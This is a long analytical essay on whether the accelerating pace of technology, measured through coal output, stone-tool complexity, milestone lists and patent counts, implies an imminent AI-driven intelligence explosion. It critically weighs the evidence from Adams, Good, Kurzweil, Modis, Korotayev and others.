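# The acceleration of technology over human history and what it implies for AI

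## The argument from the history of tools

Technology means tools and the knowledge of how to make and use them. Human ancestors were making stone tools more than three million years ago, and for most of the time since then, tools changed so slowly that nobody could have noticed a change in their lifetime. Farming, writing and the wheel appeared within the last twelve thousand years, and antibiotics, computers and the internet within the last hundred. Several writers have forecast from this pattern that another sharp rise in the pace of change is due about now, that artificial intelligence (AI) will drive it, and that the resulting AI could be something its makers would not recognise.

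People seldom write the argument out in full. Step by step, it runs roughly like this:

1. People build tools with the help of earlier tools, so gains compound.
2. The pace of technological change has therefore risen over human history.
3. AI can take over the making of tools, including the making of better AI.
4. So change will speed up sharply, and soon.
5. So advanced AI may quickly become unrecognisable to its makers.

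This raises two questions, whether there is a sharp acceleration around now and, if so, whether unrecognisable AI follows from it. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other. The world economy could start doubling every few years because of AI systems that engineers understand quite well. An AI system could also become incomprehensible to its makers while the economy keeps growing at a few percent a year.

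### Why gains might compound

People use tools to make better tools, as when a lathe cuts the screws for a better lathe. Knowledge builds up in a similar way. Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" for know-how that has grown over generations until no one person could have invented it alone. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes between improving tools that exploit a known natural effect and putting a new effect to use. Derex attributes the open-ended character of human culture to the discovery of new effects. If that is right, compounding isn't automatic, because people could improve the bow for a thousand years without inventing the rifle.

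A stronger version of step 1 rests on how goods combine. Three goods allow four possible combinations of two or more, while ten allow 1,013. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) built a model in which all new goods come from combining or modifying earlier ones. It produces many millennia of almost no change and then a sudden takeoff, which they identify with the Industrial Revolution. *The TAP equation* (2022) mathematically analyzes a related model in which only some possible combinations become real and some existing objects drop out of use. Typical solutions still grow so fast that they effectively reach infinity in a finite time, although the number of objects stays finite at every step.

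These models show that a long period of little change can lead to an explosion without any outside cause. They don't show that combining existing things actually caused the explosion, and most such combinations are useless. A process that depends only on the number of existing goods should also have kept accelerating after 1800, so any long slowdown since then would count against this explanation, or at least against the idea that nothing else matters.

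### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Compounding" can mean exponential or super-exponential growth, and the argument needs the second, more extreme kind. A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double at its present rate of growth. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, and super-exponential when it keeps shrinking. The table shows two quantities that both start at 1 in year 0. One doubles every 1,000 years. The other takes 1,000 years to double the first time, 500 the second, then 250, and so on.

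| Size | Year reached with a constant doubling time | Year reached when the doubling time halves at each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 1,750 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 1,875 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 1,998 |
| Infinity | Never | 2,000 |

The right-hand column ends at 2,000 because the sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + ... approaches 2,000 but never exceeds it, however many terms are added. The sizes in that column fit the formula 2,000 / (2,000 − *t*), where *t* is the year, and the formula divides by zero when *t* reaches 2,000. Such growth is called hyperbolic. It is super-exponential, and its formula reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. No real quantity of tools, people or money becomes infinite, so the formula must stop describing the world by then. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population.

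Super-exponential growth need not reach infinity in a finite time. If successive doublings took 1,000 years, then 500, then 333, then 250 (1,000 divided by one, two, three, four), the total time would grow without limit, so the quantity would never reach infinity. Hyperbolic growth requires stronger feedback. In the table's right-hand column, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the size doubles. Step 1 would produce exactly this pattern if doubling the number of tools doubled the percentage rate at which they increased, and toolmaking got no harder along the way.

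The distinction matters because no date is special in plain exponential growth. The next doubling takes 1,000 years in year 9,000, just as it did in year 0. On ordinary axes, an exponential curve always seems to turn upwards near its right-hand edge, wherever that edge is, so people at any point along it could look back and conclude that growth had just taken off. Compounding implies a sharp acceleration *now* only if the doubling time has kept shrinking or some new cause shortens it.

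### What "unrecognisable" means

A world is recognisable, in a loose sense, if a person from an earlier time could still find their way in it. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog essay on the long-run effects of AI, lists assumptions behind present-day economics and politics that very capable AI and robots would overturn: labour is scarce and can't be manufactured, skills take years to acquire and can't be copied in seconds, and most output goes to meeting people's needs. A visitor to a world where none of this held would be more deeply lost than a medieval peasant who has to learn about light switches. According to the essay, such a world could well arrive within fifty years, but claims that it is a few years off should be discounted.

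An AI system is recognisable if its makers can still identify its design, its abilities and its reasons for acting. They may be able to identify some of these but not others. For example, engineers may know exactly how they built a system but be surprised by what it can do, or know what it can do but misunderstand why it does it.

Technologies that baffle the public are normal. The historian Henry Adams complained in 1909 that an average man of 1850 could follow the chemist Humphry Davy or Charles Darwin but not James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist of electromagnetism. But Maxwell's fellow physicists could follow him. Step 5 is the much stronger claim that AI will baffle the people who built it.

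### From coal to thinking machines

Adams (1904), in *A Law of Acceleration*, had already quantified step 2 using the world's coal output, which, counted as usable power, had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905, halved it for every ten years going back, and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. He lacked figures for the years before about 1820. For the eighteenth century he proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, remarking that the exact period mattered little once one admitted the acceleration, and he tentatively extended the same rate back to 1400. He concluded that, at the rate of progress since 1800, an American of the year 2000 would think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind".

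Adams's measured figures show a constant doubling time, which is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration comes entirely from the longer doubling times he assumed for the centuries without data. This problem also arises in later versions of the argument.

In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909), an essay collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams went further and gave a date. He divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. That date depends heavily on when the mechanical phase ends. If it lasted another hundred years, thought would reach its limit in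 about 2025. The rule also depends on the unit of time. In months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years, instead of the more than seventeen that Adams calculated.

Step 3 comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

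Good also reached step 5. He expected people to partly understand the first machine, because they would probably model it on themselves. Machines would design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess. He noted that even a machine that refused to build a successor could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He was wrong in thinking it more likely than not that all this would begin before the end of the twentieth century, but the design he predicted, a very large artificial neural network trained partly by reward and correction, was close.

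Unlike Adams's argument, Good's uses no history. It would be no stronger or weaker if technology had never sped up before. Its weak point is the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the difficulty of designing a better machine grows faster than the designers' ability, the chain of improvements slows down and there is no explosion.

Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), by the economist Max Roser, links the acceleration of technology to AI. Its main chart is a spiral timeline that starts with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, and covers 200,000 years per turn. The control of fire comes twelve turns later. Roser unrolls the spiral to fit in the last 12,000 years, although several thousand years still separated farming, writing and the wheel. He stretches the scale again from 1800 to make room for the inventions since. Roser argues that intelligence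 is the main driver of innovation, so AI could compress changes that now take decades into a year or less.

The timeline shows a clear contrast between past and present, but it plots inventions that one author judged important and gives no growth rate. The apparent pattern also depends on the time scale. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a study of sudden shifts in culture, points out that human tool kits can seem to grow exponentially over long spans yet grow in steps at a finer scale, with long periods of little change between bursts.

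Recent versions of the argument rely more on Good's mechanism than on the long record. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, overall research effort should surge, and they think a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade is likely. They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

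Some companies now plan to build the chain Good described, in which one AI builds a second and the second builds a third. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that leading AI companies talk increasingly of having an AI system do more of the work of designing its successor, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) mentions a start-up, Recursive, devoted entirely to this goal. Some evidence suggests that AI could take on more of this work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of decisions in AI research in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. It also cites a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that there was a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028.

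AI can be good at research tasks without improving itself recursively. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the defining feature of recursive improvement is that each round's gains add to the capacity for the next, and a growing AI share of the work does not demonstrate that. Some critics doubt that recursive improvement will be explosively fast. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts the AI researcher François Chollet among those who expect basic constraints or diminishing returns to prevent the rapid emergence of systems beyond human comprehension.

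### A dispute about how to read history

Well-informed people disagree widely about what technological history implies for AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute is largely about the history and direction of technological change, and much less about AI itself. One camp, which the paper calls transformationalists, includes the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its members hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, either inevitably (the "strong" form) or probably (the "weak" form). The skeptics are a looser group. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the trajectory that transformationalists project, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

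They say three questions divide the camps: whether a non-biological intelligence can exist and people could tell if they had made one, over what time frame it makes sense to predict technology, and what path innovation will take. For the third question, they describe three possible worlds: a singularity if new ideas arrive faster than new bottlenecks, steady growth if ideas keep pace with bottlenecks, and stagnation if ideas fall behind. They hold that none of the three questions can be settled by scientific proof.

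Skeptics can also mistake a favourite curve for a law. Fisher and Severini's example is the forecaster Theodore Modis, who believes that growth under competition follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72% of the population. In the United States, adoption has since reached about 92%.

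They seem right about the time frame. No measurement can settle whether a forecast should start from the first stone flake, the steam engine or the microchip, and the choice strongly affects the shape of the curve. But they treat the path of innovation as more of a philosophical question than it is. Where records exist, we can measure doubling times and the research effort behind each new advance. Those measurements won't prove what happens next, but they can give us reason to think one of the three worlds is much more likely than another. The question about non-biological intelligence matters less than it appears to, because steps 3 and 4 need only machines that can invent, whether or not we call that intelligence.

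Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments that believe transformative AI is inevitable have a strong motive to build it first. They argue that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Curves of technological progress don't capture this effect.

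## What stone tools show about the first three million years

Adams's coal figures went back only to about 1820. Stone tools go back 3.3 million years, and no other artefacts cover that whole period, because wood, hide and rope rot. This makes stone tools the best check on the early part of step 2, the claim that the pace of technological change has risen over human history. Most of the toolmakers were not modern humans but earlier hominins, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

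### Toolkits that lasted a million years

The basic operation has hardly varied. The maker hits a stone, called the core, to break off a sharp-edged flake. But the amount of work the maker did before and after the blow changed. Most of the starting dates below are for Africa and come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026).

| Toolkit | What the makers did | Earliest evidence | How long it lasted |
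|---|---|---|---|
| Lomekwi 3 | Struck large flakes from heavy stones | 3.3 million years ago | Unknown (a single site) |
| Oldowan | Struck small, sharp flakes from a hand-held cobble | 2.9 million years ago | Over a million years |
| Acheulean | Flaked a stone on both faces into a handaxe or cleaver | 1.76 million years ago | About 1.5 million years |
| Prepared cores | Shaped the core first, so that the next flake came off in a planned form | About 900,000 years ago | Over 800,000 years |
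| Blades and composite tools | Struck long, narrow flakes; fixed stones to handles | Perhaps 500,000 years ago, common after about 300,000 | Into the last few thousand years |

Some later toolkits lasted for much less time. In Europe the Mousterian, a Neanderthal toolkit that relied on flakes planned in advance, lasted from 300,000 or 250,000 to about 40,000 years ago, according to *The Mousterian in North-Western Tuscany*. The Still Bay spear points of southern Africa lasted only from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago. Part of this shortening comes from how archaeologists label toolkits. Paige (2022) points out in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* that they have no common rule for where one toolkit ends and the next begins, and that a broad label like "Oldowan" can cover a good deal of variety.

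The start of the record is uncertain too. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence from Lomekwi 3 controversial. But Key thinks hominins were flaking stone well before Lomekwi 3, and estimates from how the known sites are spaced in time that they began about 3.89 million years ago.

Braun and colleagues also provide the clearest case of a toolkit that stayed the same. At Namorotukunan in Kenya they dug up 1,290 artefacts from three layers, about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years old. In all three, the makers mainly produced small, sharp flakes and chose fine-grained stone that breaks predictably. The layers span about 300,000 years, or some 12,000 generations of 25 years, during which the land dried out, wildfires became more common and shrubs spread. *Earliest Olduvai hominins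 exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* reports a similar case from Tanzania, where hominins used the same set of tools in meadows, woodland and near-desert over 235,000 years.

Hominins could have lost the skill and reinvented it in the time between the three layers. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found no gap long enough, relative to the rest of the record, to suggest that toolmaking had died out. The analysis could have missed shorter losses of the skill.

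Such long standstills are consistent with the idea that technology compounds, because a hyperbolic curve is nearly flat for most of its length. But the record would also look like this if nothing were compounding, so we can't use the early record to decide between the two.

### Counting the steps

Paige and Perreault (2024) measured the change in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*. They counted the distinct steps in published descriptions of 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites across the world. Striking with a hard hammer is one step, turning the core is another, and grinding its edge before the blow is a third. Paige's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the study, lists 33 possible steps.

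They then set a baseline for how many steps toolmakers could reach without cumulative culture, using the tools of living apes, stone flaking by inexperienced people, and experiments in which the knapper chose at random where to strike. Chimpanzees score two steps for cracking nuts with a hammer and anvil, and six for making brush-tipped sticks to fish for termites. Random flaking reaches five, and Paige notes that it even yields some pieces that look like handaxes. The full baseline ranges from one step to six.

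Until 1.8 million years ago, the sequences for making stone tools had only two to four steps, well within the baseline, ScienceAlert reports. From then until about 600,000 years ago they had four to seven, and afterwards five to 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins probably depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. That may be before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans split.

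The growth rate itself increased. The longest sequence went from four steps to seven in 1.2 million years, then from seven to 18 in the next 600,000. If the growth rate was constant within each period, the doubling time fell from about 1.5 million years to about 440,000. Even the later rate is far too slow to be evidence about whether anything special should happen this century.

The date of the speed-up is uncertain. Of the 56 sequences in the dissertation, only 12 are older than about 770,000 years, and the longest of 44 sequences will usually be longer than the longest of 12 even if nothing has changed. Paige tested this by repeatedly thinning out the recent sites until they were as sparse as the old ones. The most likely dates for the speed-up still fell within the past million years, but the 90% range stretched from the present to 3.39 million years ago, nearly the whole record. In the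 dissertation, hominins also pass the baseline by about 1.8 million years ago, over a million years earlier than in the published study. The difference seems to depend largely on how much weight to give a few sequences of about seven steps.

### What rotted, and what stone stopped recording

A termite-fishing stick takes six steps to make and would leave no trace after a few years in the ground. Hominins three million years ago could have had wooden tools more elaborate than their stone ones, but ancient wood survives only in rare conditions, such as waterlogged ground. According to Key, wooden structures, digging sticks and spears date back at least 400,000 years, nearly three million years after the first known stone tools. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi says that wooden structures,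 ropes and nets may have involved cumulative culture earlier than stone tools did. If so, the real rise was more gradual than the count of steps implies.

However, the surge in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real and not merely the result of better preservation, according to a test cited in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025).

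Stone tools alone also understate recent technological progress. In the dissertation, the longest sequence belongs to blades from Finland about 10,000 years old, and even the elaborate stone adzes that Hawaiians made about 200 years ago did not surpass it. Paige also counted the kinds of stone technology in 1,195 collections. The richest, with 17 kinds, is about 200,000 years old, and no collection from the past 12,000 years has more than 16. By these measures, technology did not advance while people invented farming, writing and steel, because the measures leave out the other materials people had moved on to.

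### Why short intervals make change look fast

Comparing old and recent rates of change introduces another bias, because rates measured over longer intervals are slower. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) collected 573 measured rates of change in the size of artefacts, such as the length of spear points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of pipe stems. Each rate is the change in the natural logarithm of the size, divided by the time between two dated samples. Rates measured over intervals ten times longer were about a quarter as fast.

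A typical artefact changed by about 2.2% over one year and about 42% over 1,000 years. If it had kept growing at the one-year rate, it would have ended up more than three billion times its original size. Changes partly cancel out because fashions reverse, and a pot can only get so thick before it stops being useful. Older finds tend to lie further apart in time, so their measured rates of change are lower even if people were changing their tools just as often.

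Here is an invented case. Suppose hunters switch between 40 mm and 44 mm arrowheads every 100 years, and do so for tens of thousands of years. An archaeologist compares pairs of finds, some far apart and some close together:

| Time between the two finds | Change in length | Apparent change per century |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 years (oldest layers) | 10% | 0.1% |
| 900 years | 10% | 1.1% |
| 100 years (newest layers) | 10% | 10% |

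Change seems to have become about a hundred times faster, yet the hunters' habits never altered.

Perreault concludes that this effect explains at least part of the apparent speed-up in the archaeological record. It probably doesn't explain all of it. The length of an arrowhead can rise and fall indefinitely, but an increase from four steps to 18 is a difference in what people could make, whatever the interval. His data also cover sizes within continuous local traditions, and he thinks such data tend to miss the fastest changes. The effect is most misleading in comparisons between a decade of recent change and an average over millennia.

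### Better toolmakers, better teaching or more people

Between the first stone tools and the first modern humans, hominin brains roughly tripled in size, and hands changed too. Key notes that preparing the edge of a core before striking it, which began about 500,000 years ago, takes more force than earlier ways of handling cores and may have required a more human-like hand. The long record therefore doesn't separate the compounding in step 1 from the effects of biological change. Part of the speed-up may have come from more capable toolmakers, which is closer to Good's argument about machines than to the idea that tools lead to more tools. But a jump in technology doesn't prove a jump in biology, because the model in *Game-Changing Innovations* produces abrupt shifts from cultural change alone.

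Teaching is another candidate. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that fixing a stone to a handle with adhesive is extremely hard to learn just by watching. Colagè and d'Errico assessed what kind of teaching would have been needed to pass on 103 Stone Age practices from one generation to the next. They infer that hominins could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and some speech, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that modern language reached its tipping point between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. This fits the count of steps well. But they infer the teaching from the difficulty of the practices, so their timeline can't independently show that better teaching caused the harder practices. Mesoudi suggests that language and complex toolmaking may have evolved together.

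The third proposed cause is population. Joseph Henrich set out the best-known model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies typically fall short by an amount *a*, but they vary, with a spread *b*, and now and then one turns out better than the original. The more people try, the better the best copy is likely to be. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by about

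−*a* + *b*(ln *N* + 0.577)

Skill holds steady at the population size where the two terms cancel, and decays in smaller groups. A group needs about 620 people to keep a skill for which *a* is seven times *b*, and about 4,550 to keep a harder one for which *a* is nine times *b*. A group of 4,000 would keep the first skill and slowly lose the second.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record, with about two dozen items. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish, but later stopped doing both. Henrich argues that the island had too few people to maintain the harder skills.

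In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same pattern by counting the kinds of tools that ten Pacific island societies used to gather food from the sea. Malekula, with 1,100 people by their figures, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Contact between islands also seemed to increase the variety of tools. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people but plenty of contact with its neighbours, had 43 kinds, while the more isolated Manus, with 13,000 people, had 28.

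Ten islands is a small sample, and better fishing gear could have led to larger populations by feeding more people. But when Mark Collard and colleagues compared 20 hunter-gatherer groups in *Causes of Toolkit Variation Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2005), they found that the risk of running short of food predicted how elaborate the groups' tools were, while population size did not. The anthropologist Dwight Read also argued in 2006 that Tasmania's simple toolkit was adequate for life there. If he is right, there was less of a loss for Henrich's model to explain.

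The model also depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines it by how tightly the parts of a technique depend on one another. Striking an Oldowan flake involves four nested levels of action, and striking a late Acheulean one involves six, because the maker must first prepare the core. With this definition, population size matters much less in the models. Some experiments show that group size affects whether people keep a complex technology, but, as *Complexity and technological evolution* points out, they don't test whether technology becomes more complex.

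The case that small, isolated groups can lose skills therefore seems stronger than the case that adding people to a large, well-connected population speeds up invention. Theories that use population to explain the growth of the world economy depend on the second claim.

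## Lists of milestones and counts of inventions

Stone tools are a poor guide to the last 12,000 years, so some writers have listed great events, from farming to computers, and measured the time between them. Others have counted thousands of inventions.

### A straight line from the first cells to the web

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, builds on methods from the stage before, so progress accelerates. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits and levels off in an S-curve. Then a new method takes over and the overall growth continues. Successful fields also attract more money, which speeds them up further.

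Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The total is 20,460 years if the rate doubles in a single step at the start of each decade, from 2 times the year-2000 rate in the first decade to 1,024 times in the tenth. If the rate grows smoothly instead, the total is only about 14,800 years.

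He supported the law with a chart, best known from *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). Each point is a milestone, such as the first cells, the first mammals, farming or the personal computer. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the milestone happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. The gap was two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten.

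The points fall close to a sloping straight line, on which the gap after an event is always roughly half the event's age. Milestones arriving at a steady pace would have formed a flat line. Kurzweil takes this as evidence of one continuous acceleration running from biology into human technology. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats the law as proof that a "Singularity" is inevitable, and expects it by 2045. He uses the term to mean change too fast for unaided people to follow, not that anything will become infinite.

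### Recent events crowd every list

The main objection to these lists is that people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), the forecaster Theodore Modis, who collected much of the data behind Kurzweil's charts, raises this objection to his own work. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. He thinks this bias could explain all of the apparent acceleration.

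To see how, imagine a world that produces exactly one notable invention a year and never speeds up. In the year 2000, a historian there draws up a short list of milestones. She knows less about earlier times, so she spaces her choices more widely the further back she goes, and each event is half as old as the one before:

| Age of the event in 2000 | Time until the next event on her list | Inventions in that time |
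|---|---|---|
| 8,000 years | 4,000 years | 4,000 |
| 4,000 years | 2,000 years | 2,000 |
| 2,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 |
| 1,000 years | 500 years | 500 |
| 500 years | 250 years | 250 |

On Kurzweil's axes, her list makes a straight line, even though the pace of invention never changed. The apparent rate in year *t* is 2 / (2000 − *t*) milestones per year, which goes to infinity in 2000 only because she wrote the list then. A historian who chose milestones the same way in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, with the rate going to infinity in 1000.

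Real lists look much like hers. Modis puts writing and the wheel 4,907 years before 2000, democracy and the Buddha 2,437, the fall of Rome 1,440, the printing press 539, the steam engine 223, modern physics 100, and the transistor 50. His 27 milestones run from the big bang to the transistor, and each is on average 47% as old as the one before.

In reply to the charge that he picked events selectively, Kurzweil wrote that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points still gathered around a line.

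That agreement shows that the line isn't the product of one compiler's taste, but it can't rule out a bias that all the compilers share. They all looked back from roughly the same date, with much the same surviving evidence, so they may all have seen recent events in more detail than distant ones.

Modis considers only twelve of the fifteen lists independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer sent him events without dates, and Modis filled in the dates himself. He based another list on his own guesses. Some sources were weak, including an assignment a biology professor posted online for a class. Modis then grouped 302 events into 28 "canonical" milestones, using time intervals that are wider for older events. This grouping alone would tend to spread the milestones evenly along a logarithmic scale.

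The acceleration may still be real. Writing and the steam engine are recent, and some early stone toolkits lasted for over a million years. But the chart would look much the same with or without an acceleration, so it is weak evidence for one. The measurement-interval effect, which makes change look slower over longer spans, is another reason for caution.

### From milestones to dates

Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all his milestones were about equally important. Shorter gaps then imply more change per milestone. An exponential curve fitted this series almost as well as one based on an S-curve, in which the change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls. Their forecasts were very different:

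| Future milestone | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Under the exponential fit, milestones would have arrived every six days by 2022, and infinite change would have followed within a year. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a twenty-year update, Modis reports that the three milestones due by then never came. He suggests the one expected around 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

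The failed forecast is good evidence against that curve, since infinite change hasn't happened. It is weaker evidence that change has slowed, because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else might have included the neural networks that transformed AI in the 2010s. The S-curve isn't very trustworthy either. It is symmetrical and peaks in the mid-1990s, so Modis infers that the universe will end in about 15 billion years.

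Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, re-analysed Modis's milestones by converting each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones a year. The formula that fitted best was very close to

2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

which gives a finite-time singularity in 2029. Korotayev points out that this growth is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. The difference is enormous over long periods. If the rate of progress had always doubled every decade, it would have been about 10<sup>30</sup> times slower in the year 1000 than in 2000. On the hyperbolic curve, it was only about 35 times slower.

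Korotayev then applied the same method to a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled from entirely different sources. The two lists share few events over long stretches of the past, yet Panov's produced almost the same formula, with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev sees this as evidence of a real regularity in evolution. But he doesn't expect an explosion. World population once followed a similar curve and stopped following it in the early 1970s, and he thinks technological change has also begun to slow.

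But Korotayev's formula is almost identical to the imaginary historian's, 2 / (2000 − *t*). If compilers tend to pick each event to be about half as old as the one before, they will get this formula, a near-perfect fit and a singularity not far from their own time. This could happen with Panov's and Modis's lists even if they shared no sources, because both men were looking back from about 2000.

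The exact date also deserves little weight. Moving it by thirty years barely affects the fit to gaps of a thousand years or more, so the date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, argues that independent calculations agree on a turning point around the middle of this century. But Korotayev notes that Panov's calculation gave 2004 and that Kurzweil never fitted a formula to his milestones.

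### Counting inventions instead of choosing them

A count of thousands of inventions depends less on personal taste. The physicist Jonathan Huebner used one in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) and found that innovation had peaked in 1873. According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), his data were 7,200 "significant" innovations since the end of the Dark Ages, taken from a reference book on the history of science and technology, and US patents since 1790. Huebner divided the innovations by world population and the patents by US population. Patents per head peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999.

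Huebner compared a model in which technology grows exponentially forever with one in which it approaches an economic limit, beyond which further inventions aren't worth making. The model with a limit fitted better. It implied that technology had already reached 85% of the limit, and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. *The declining rate of technological innovation* (Dienekes, 2005), a blog post on the work, mentions a bolder forecast that innovation per head would fall to medieval levels by 2024.

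Whether innovation appears to be slowing depends heavily on whether we divide by population. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005), a reply to Huebner, argues that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of humanity. If most population growth happens where few people have the means to invent, innovation per head will fall even if inventors are as productive as ever. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the rate per head could have halved while the total number of innovations each year doubled. The total matters more for step 2, because an invention can spread far beyond the country where it was made.

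Other long lists give some support to Huebner's count. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a correlation of 0.865 with the events in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, but warns that changes in patent law distort the patent figures. Historians may also need decades to recognise which inventions mattered, in which case a book from around 2000 would undercount the 1980s and 1990s. That undercount would hide a recent acceleration, whereas the tendency to forget remote events exaggerates one.

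Combining different kinds of counts also causes problems. *Inventive processes in nature* charts innovations per billion people, using a timeline of inventions for the early points and patent applications for the last two. To make the figures comparable, it assumes that 2% of applications succeed, meaning that the invention gets some real use. If the true share were 4%, the last two points would be twice as high.

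### Breakthroughs in the wording of patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) picked out important inventions without asking historians, by comparing the wording of US patents from 1840 onwards. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that it introduced an idea that others took up. The highest scorers count as breakthroughs. The more usual method is to count how often later patents cite an earlier one, but the US patent office didn't record citations consistently until after 1947, according to the American Economic Association.

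The results show three waves. The first, in the 1880s, was driven by electricity and transport, the second, in the 1920s and 1930s, by chemicals and electricity, and the third, after 1980, by computers and communications. The high-scoring patents include many that a historian would also choose. *Which revolution is more historic*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, lists the telephone, the light bulb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane among them. The scores also predict later citations and track the market value of patents, according to a 2018 version by Kelly and colleagues.

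Poets&Quants' *Kellogg's Papanikolaou Breakthrough Innovations Are Alive and Well* (2019) reports that the researchers consider the current wave comparable to the earlier booms. This counts against Huebner, because breakthroughs didn't dwindle after the nineteenth century, and against Kurzweil, because a hyperbolic curve heading for 2029 should have made the latest wave far larger than the one in the 1880s.

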